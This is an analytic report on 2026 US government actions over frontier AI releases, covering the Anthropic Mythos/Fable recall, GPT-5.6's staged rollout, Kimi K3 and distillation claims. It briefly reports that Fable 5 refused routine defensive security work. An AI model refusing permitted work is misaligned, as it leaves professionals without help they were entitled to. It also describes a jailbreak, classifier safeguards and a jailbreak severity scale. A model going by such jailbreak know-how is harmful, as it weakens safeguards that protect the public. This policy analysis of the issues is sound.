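Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff spoke to officials almost every day after the shutdown. On Monday 15 June, some of them went to a meeting at the Commerce Department that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also joined, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks thought had reduced the friction.

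OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 in the same weeks and agreed to hold it back when officials asked. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public by 9 July.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month, so many of them probably still had to wait.

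Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that every organisation on the list was American. A French engineer at an American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order cut off that access within days.

Lutnick released Mythos 5 first, although it has weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account.

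According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards". He did not elaborate, so outsiders could not tell what the company had done to satisfy him. He also kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

The second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" fit poorly with the administration's insistence a week later that AI companies needed no permission.

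Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and foreign partners, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had the model. A licence was no longer required by then, but Anthropic was limiting access by agreement with officials, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6.

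### What Anthropic changed in Fable 5

The main technical change was a new classifier to screen users' requests. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.
- High-risk uses that attackers and professional testers share, such as breaking into a network or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.
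- Low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, or repairing flaws that somebody has already identified.

Fable's classifiers are supposed to block every request in the first two groups. They also block many in the third and some in the fourth, and Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers who disguise their requests, but it also blocks more people doing ordinary work. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider margin than it gave any earlier model.

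Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got only partway through this margin. The new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker.

The figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, and Anthropic expects people to find more. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which is higher than Anthropic claimed. According to Anthropic, CAISI made the broader judgment that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5 but hard to reconcile with the recall, because the old safeguards had alarmed the government.

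The change caused more false alarms for programmers, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work.

### Whether the order worked

The order worked as a way of putting pressure on Anthropic. Officials wanted the company to treat Amazon's report as a serious problem, and within 18 days they had a fix and a set of promises. Anthropic probably would not have agreed to as much, or as quickly, with Fable 5 still on sale.

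The security benefit is much harder to identify. Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could match what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. Requests that Fable 5 blocks go to Opus 4.8, so users who try Amazon's technique today may get the same help there unless Opus's own safeguards stop them.

The classifier also does not address the danger Lutnick had cited in his first letter, that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, because it checks only what a user asks for, regardless of who the user is. The promises to look for malicious activity and report it come closer to addressing that danger.

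A defender of the order could answer that nobody has publicly tested the technique on a flaw that only a model as strong as Mythos could find, and that the new classifier also shuts off that possibility. That is a stronger reason for wanting the fix than for taking the model away from everyone while Anthropic built the classifier.

### What Anthropic promised

According to Reuters reporting relayed by Sobhan, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He said his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep its commitments.

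Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

- It will give government testers early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will get the safeguards as well as the model, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and send its threat reports to the government before publishing them. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order created.
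- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will help write a voluntary standard for security and testing that all frontier developers can share.

None of these is a legal duty that a court could enforce. If Anthropic broke any of the three undertakings in the letter, BIS could try to impose a new licence requirement. The company could then lose its foreign customers again, and it would face the usual penalties if it violated the requirement. But BIS would need a legal basis for the requirement, as it did in June, and neither of the provisions Lutnick cited makes a broken promise a ground for one. He would have to find a new risk of military-intelligence use, or argue that the old one had come back.

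The first, second and fourth items on Anthropic's list overlap with what Lutnick asked for, so he could probably treat a failure to do any of them as a breach. The promises of teams and computing power seem to be purely voluntary. Most of the list is also too vague for a breach to be clear. Anthropic did not say how many days of early access the testers would get or how much computing power it would provide. The promise to report malicious activity is the easiest to check, at least when someone outside the company discovers an attack that Anthropic knew about and did not report.

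Early access was not new. People close to the company say officials tested and approved Fable 5 before launch. If so, early access alone would not have prevented the June dispute. The promise to notify officials about jailbreaks might have prevented it, because the White House first heard about the jailbreak behind the dispute from Amazon's chief executive.

Commercial pressure may do more than the letter to make Anthropic keep its word. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

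### A scale for judging jailbreaks

In June the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in early July. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, was not in the initial group.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a level. They can then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

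Amazon's finding is a good test case because Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the research, have both described it in some detail.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at expert level, or a big time-saver for experts | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on more than one flaw |
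| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill with AI models and few attempts | Mixed: the request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get working scripts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to stumble on | High: asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so Amazon's finding scores CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other criteria would count too, and the last of them would raise the level. The result therefore depends on the same untested question about flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

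Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been severe because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. So whenever a developer releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models become less serious on this scale.

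Anthropic's scale is open to suspicion because the company wrote it just after the dispute and its own case gets the lowest mark. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed something similar on 26 June, before Anthropic's version appeared. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works only in a single exchange or also over long tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Like Anthropic's scale, it treats help already available elsewhere as less serious, though a low score on that point does not end the assessment.

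The bigger difference is who decides. Anthropic's draft is mainly a tool for developers to sort reports and explain them to officials. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and choose a response based on the result, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Testing other companies' models would have been especially useful in June, because Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models only on the day the order ended.

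### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 customers.

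The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. The source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

None of these officials cited a power to compel OpenAI, and the June executive order gave them none. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge, since the White House had made this request and the Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic.

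How closely GPT-5.6 resembled Mythos is also uncertain. A source told Gold that both OpenAI and the administration considered the two models "on par". OpenAI reported that its flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. However, when OpenAI tested Sol on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete working attack by itself. Mythos had caused such alarm because it could do that unaided.

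OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the approved customers on 26 June. Its announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman had told staff more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that it submitted names and officials gave feedback. Altman's version is probably the most candid, since he had no reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees. A blog post by the law firm Steptoe adds that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

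The company complied but objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It said it was complying because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release. Altman posted that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. Altman told CNBC that Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the process, which he called a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, Quartz reported. Most news outlets called the outcome a clearance, but the White House rejected that word.

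### A request obeyed and an order obeyed

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited release, and went nearly three weeks without Fable 5. Yet OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone at any time, while Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign customer.

The request also disrupted OpenAI less than the order disrupted Anthropic. The request came before launch, so no customer lost a tool they relied on, and OpenAI could keep its foreign engineers working on the model. Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were using, and for two weeks the order barred its foreign staff from the models they were supposed to fix.

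In one respect, though, the order left the company better off, because an order is easier to challenge in court than a request. It was a signed document with two legal provisions that lawyers could dispute, and a customer did sue over it. A company that has agreed to a request has little to take to court. The firms missing from OpenAI's list had even less, because on paper OpenAI had chosen to serve others first. The request's terms were also broader than the order's, since Americans needed approval too.

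The order may also have influenced OpenAI's choice. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request and lost both models by the evening. Fear alone cannot explain why OpenAI agreed, since it had been cooperating with officials since before that happened, but it almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic.

### Licensing, a stopgap or favouritism

Many commentators concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models without admitting it. Lee (2026) titled an article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and Kahn wrote that officials seemed to be inventing the rules as they went. The best evidence for this view is the customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 and Lutnick's remark that he had approved Fable 5. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but in late June a developer with a model this strong still had good reason to think it needed officials'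 agreement.

If anything, the word "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, since a company applying for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and overly complex but at least predictable, and described what had replaced them as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Congress never gave the president explicit authority to control releases.

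The more charitable reading is that officials were improvising until a proper process was ready, and OpenAI defended its cooperation in these terms. The delays were short, and the executive order had set an August deadline for the framework. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that governments may properly recall dangerous products, including AI models, but criticised this recall as opaque and possibly lawless. Mowshowitz calls the policy terrible in a newsletter post, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, but concedes that the first few weeks of a delay do little harm, because companies need some of that time anyway. Mowshowitz also points out that such delays slow the release of models, not their development.

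Some of the effects outlast the delay, which weakens the stopgap argument. Kahn argued that customers, especially in Europe, had learned not to depend on an American model for anything essential. On 3 August, five Democratic senators similarly warned the administration that a "black-box" process would push companies and governments towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Even David Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable 5, had warned by the end of June that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

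Others suspected favouritism. The Polish site GeekWeek's *ChatGPT pod kontrolą rządu Trumpa. Urzędnik zdecyduje, kto skorzysta z nowej wersji* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security professionals that beat Mythos on some tests, remained available worldwide while Anthropic had to withdraw its models. While officials were reviewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI was discussing whether to give the government a stake in the company, reportedly 5%. No published evidence shows that the talks affected the review, but the government has a conflict of interest if it is reviewing OpenAI's models and may soon own part of the company.

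The best evidence that officials did not only want to hurt Anthropic is their request to OpenAI two weeks later, which held back Anthropic's main competitor. Officials treated the two companies differently, but the cases are not directly comparable because Anthropic had refused a request and OpenAI had accepted one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

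Officials seem to have rewarded compliance. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that an interviewer asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei. "They've done what we asked," he replied. "They're back on the right side."

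## Developers outside the government's reach: DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Anthropic and OpenAI gave way to the US government in June 2026. Their offices and most of their suppliers are American, so officials could do them serious harm. A government has less power over a developer abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it, and the authority answered with a binding order. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model five days after the US Treasury Secretary threatened the company with sanctions. No ban on releasing K3 applied to Moonshot, so it faced only the threat.

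### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI first. It began investigating after news reports of technical faults in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to its final decision on the case, Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the Garante that it wanted to find a shared solution, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That April, the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made the required changes by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's statement *ChatGPT*. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about four weeks after withdrawing it.

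On 28 January 2025, just after millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it how they handled personal data. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, did not cover their activities. Being based abroad does not by itself explain this response, since OpenAI was a foreign company too.

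In its order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked in Italy, and existing users could log in. New users had trouble signing up, which DeepSeek blamed on large-scale attacks. The Garante concluded that the companies were clearly serving people in Italy, and the GDPR applies to foreign companies that do so. It also found that they stored user data in China without the required protections, published their privacy policy only in English and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

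Garante Privacy's press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced that the authority had blocked DeepSeek, but the order only told the two companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not tell internet providers to block the website. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed, so to comply, DeepSeek itself would have had to block users in Italy.

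Disobeying the order was a criminal offence in Italy and could also bring a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Garante would have struggled to collect a fine from companies with no representative in the EU. The companies had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court. The Garante made the limit on data processing definitive and left the rest of its investigation open.

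The order also covered only DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian company could still run R1 on its own servers. The order did not affect this use because no data went to DeepSeek.

### Kimi K3, from launch to open weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back on sale. At first K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service, but the company promised to publish the weights. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new users, according to Graham Webster and Kevin Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world. In the company's own tests, K3 came close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat them in a few, Digital Trends reported. American technology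 shares fell sharply.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not let Chinese firms buy. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist, according to the Reuters report *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, published in The Standard.

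Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July, as it had promised. It also released a 47-page technical report and software to help others run the model.

Bessent objected to how Moonshot had built K3, and the penalties he mentioned would have punished the company for that. No order forbade Moonshot from publishing the weights, which it did on 27 July. It did accept a risk, since an open release was likely to annoy officials who were still deciding what to do.

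### The evidence on distillation and chips

Kratsios offered no public evidence beyond writing that "we have information". In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. American developers do not serve users in China, but the agencies wrote that Chinese companies get access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of engineers, and sending requests through resellers who hide where the requests come from. If a developer blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another.

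Moonshot had faced a similar accusation in February, when Anthropic reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, but it could see the traffic on its own servers.

The agencies estimated that six Chinese companies together had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but gave no figure for Fable or for Moonshot's share of its output. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot had not responded publicly by the time it released the weights. It has not published its full training data, so outsiders cannot check the data to see whether Moonshot trained on Fable's output.

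The public could use Fable for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and about two weeks in July, and Fable had classifiers meant to catch distillation. Training a model of K3's size takes much longer than that, so Moonshot could hardly have built the base model on Fable's answers. It could have used them in the final stages of training, when developers teach a finished base model to write code or follow instructions. The agencies' account fits this, since most of the skills they accuse Moonshot of copying come from those stages.

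The State Department had also told its diplomats in April that models made by covert distillation match the originals only on selected tests. If that is right, K3 is either less like Fable than Moonshot's scores suggest or owes much of its ability to something other than copying. Moonshot probably used some Fable output, given what the agencies and Anthropic have reported, but nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how much it contributed to K3.

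Kratsios made two separate claims about Moonshot's chips. He wrote that the company "acquired" GB300 servers and had "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, as quoted in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Buying the servers without a licence would have broken American export rules. Using someone else's servers in Thailand was less clearly illegal, because supporters of the Remote Access Security Act had been arguing for months that existing law did not cover it. BIS did not issue a rule against such remote use until November, which suggests that the agency also saw a gap in the law. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3.

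### Whether sanctions followed

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese firms under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the first use of that law against Chinese targets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Moonshot was not among the five. The case concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) identified the targets as Ding's startup, an incubator that had invested in it and three firms linked to the incubator.

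Officials would find it harder to use the same law against Moonshot. When the State Department accused Ding's startup of taking part in or benefiting from "significant theft of trade secrets", it could cite a criminal conviction. But Anthropic sells Fable's answers to any customer it accepts, so the government would have to argue that collecting enough of them amounts to stealing a trade secret, even though no single answer is one.

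On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List because of the risk that they would pass advanced chips to unauthorised users. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* named all seven, which included an Alibaba subsidiary but not Moonshot.

The restraint may be partly diplomatic. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several departments had already approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China can also retaliate. A week after the October sanctions, its commerce ministry proposed rules that would let it bar foreign companies that take Chinese trade secrets from trading with China or making new investments there.

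### What a government can still control

Nobody can recall K3, just as Phil Zimmermann could not recall PGP in 1991. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while K3 needs an expensive cluster of servers because its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and it uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time. Anyone can download the weights, but most people who want to use K3 will have to pay a company to run it for them. A government can regulate any such company on its territory.

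American officials would have had trouble restricting access to Moonshot's earlier models, because a cloud company could download the weights and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government forbid this. A judge might decide that the company had only received "information", which US law protects from some kinds of economic control.

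With K3, Moonshot wanted a share of the hosts' revenue. Its licence requires any "model as a service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The Indian Express quotes the terms, which cover companies that let outsiders send their own inputs to the model or train it further. They work out differently for different users:

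- A cloud company that takes in $25 million a year and sells access to K3 has to sign.
- A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff does not, however large it is.
- A shopping app that uses K3 only inside a customer-service feature does not have to sign either, but it must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Webster and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every serious host exceeds it. The contracts these hosts need with Moonshot give American regulators something to prohibit. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries when it finds a security risk, and a signed contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list that bars Americans from doing business with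 it, a host would have to end its contract, and the licence would no longer allow it to sell access to K3.

This would remove K3 from most American cloud services but would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The bank in the example could probably keep using K3, though its lawyers might object. American customers could also look for a host in another country. Moonshot could undo much of the effect by dropping the clause and letting hosts use K3 without a contract, but it would lose the revenue it wanted.

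A government can more easily control what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless they get an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. The public learned of the order only in October. The department acted under the 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon had used for its second designation of Anthropic. The order doesn't cover national security systems.

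Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin worried mainly that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the Chinese government can demand it. That is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app, but a weaker one to ban a copy of the weights running on an American server, which does not need to send anything to DeepSeek. Yet agencies must also remove other companies' products that were developed using DeepSeek, and Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) warns that many contractors must look for such products and report any they find within three business days. The order names no other Chinese developer, so it does not cover K3.

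The remaining option is to penalise the developer, which would come too late to stop the release but could make the next one harder. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips, because BIS would probably refuse the licences. Sanctions could also deter investors. *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* (Singh) reports that Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and expected to begin a final funding round in August, at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. However, Chinese chips are becoming a substitute for American ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei's chips had both made their systems work with K3 by the day after the weights came out. That helps with running the model, which is easier than training one.

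Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, when it released an open-weight model in 2026 that testers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the best yet at cyber tasks. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it did not prevent the release.

Threats had some effect on Moonshot's American customers, however. The coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. No law required Cursor to phase out Chinese models, but it told congressional investigators that it would explore doing so because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

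### The House chairmen's report

Cursor's statement appeared in a report published on 20 November by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China. They had begun investigating in April, before the Fable dispute, by writing to companies about their use of Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that they also wanted to know whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

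The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that many companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. It found no American open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. The chairmen compare this adoption to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing. They think models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

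The chairmen made twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. None of these recommendations is law, and the proposed bans would still let most private companies use K3.

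The report is less convincing on the risks the models might pose to their users. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls that part "a bit handwavy" because it warns of security problems that ordinary tests might miss but doesn't show that Chinese models have more of them than others. Uren thinks the greater danger is that Chinese models will win commercially because they are good enough and far cheaper. Uren likes the proposal for American open models best.

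### Whether restrictions hand the market to China

Critics of the June order warned that if the US government kept American models off the market, customers would turn to Chinese ones. K3's release, a month after the government had forced Fable 5 offline, seemed to prove them right. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter urging the government not to place sweeping limits on downloadable models. The number of signatories rose from 25 to 50 within a day, and they came to include OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic or Amazon.

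The usage figures support only part of this argument. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models had at least 30% of business use every week from February, four months before the Fable order. In August, 60% of the requests from the United States, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing them can't show whether the order sped up the shift. They also exclude companies that run models on their own servers, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

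Price seems to matter more to customers than availability. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Companies that choose Chinese models because they are cheap or adaptable would probably have done so even if Fable 5 had never gone offline. The order gave customers another reason to switch, since no one else can switch off a model they run themselves, but the trend had already begun.

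Supporters of restrictions reply that the most dangerous abilities still appear first at American companies. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from the public because of its hacking skills. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's new open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had about five months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model with similar skills. The chairmen cite the same example to argue that Chinese models no longer lag "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, although a five-month gap is only slightly shorter.

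A lag of that length makes a short restriction on a new American model useful, provided that defenders can use the model in the meantime. The June order mostly did not meet this condition, because it took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence. A restriction that lasts much longer than the lag achieves less. The chairmen estimate that once Zhipu's model was public, attackers could strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Withholding an American model with the same abilities would then have hindered defenders more than attackers. Weaker models can already do harm. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the early autumn.

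Distillation complicates the argument about competition. If Moonshot did learn from Fable, American releases help Chinese developers catch up, and holding a model back would slow its foreign rivals as well as its American owner. This is a reason to catch bulk copying rather than keep ordinary customers out, because a distiller needs far more answers than they do. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes the publication's technology editor as saying that you "can't stop software at the border" and have to harden your own defences.

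The competition argument is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. When Fable 5 was unavailable for a few weeks, its customers mostly switched to other American models, such as Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. But companies that want to run and modify a model themselves have few good American options. They would have even more reason to use Chinese models if Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights but could not stop Moonshot or Zhipu.

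## Release decisions from August to December 2026

Eight days after Moonshot published Kimi K3, White House officials showed American companies the voluntary review process that President Trump had ordered in June. The government then reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered more dangerous than any model it had sold before, and OpenAI released it in September. Between August and early December, developers themselves held back releases, and officials are not publicly known to have blocked or recalled an American model.

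### The framework of 4 August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

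What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it afterwards. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
- A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions close to the one the company means to launch.
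- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once a developer has released them.

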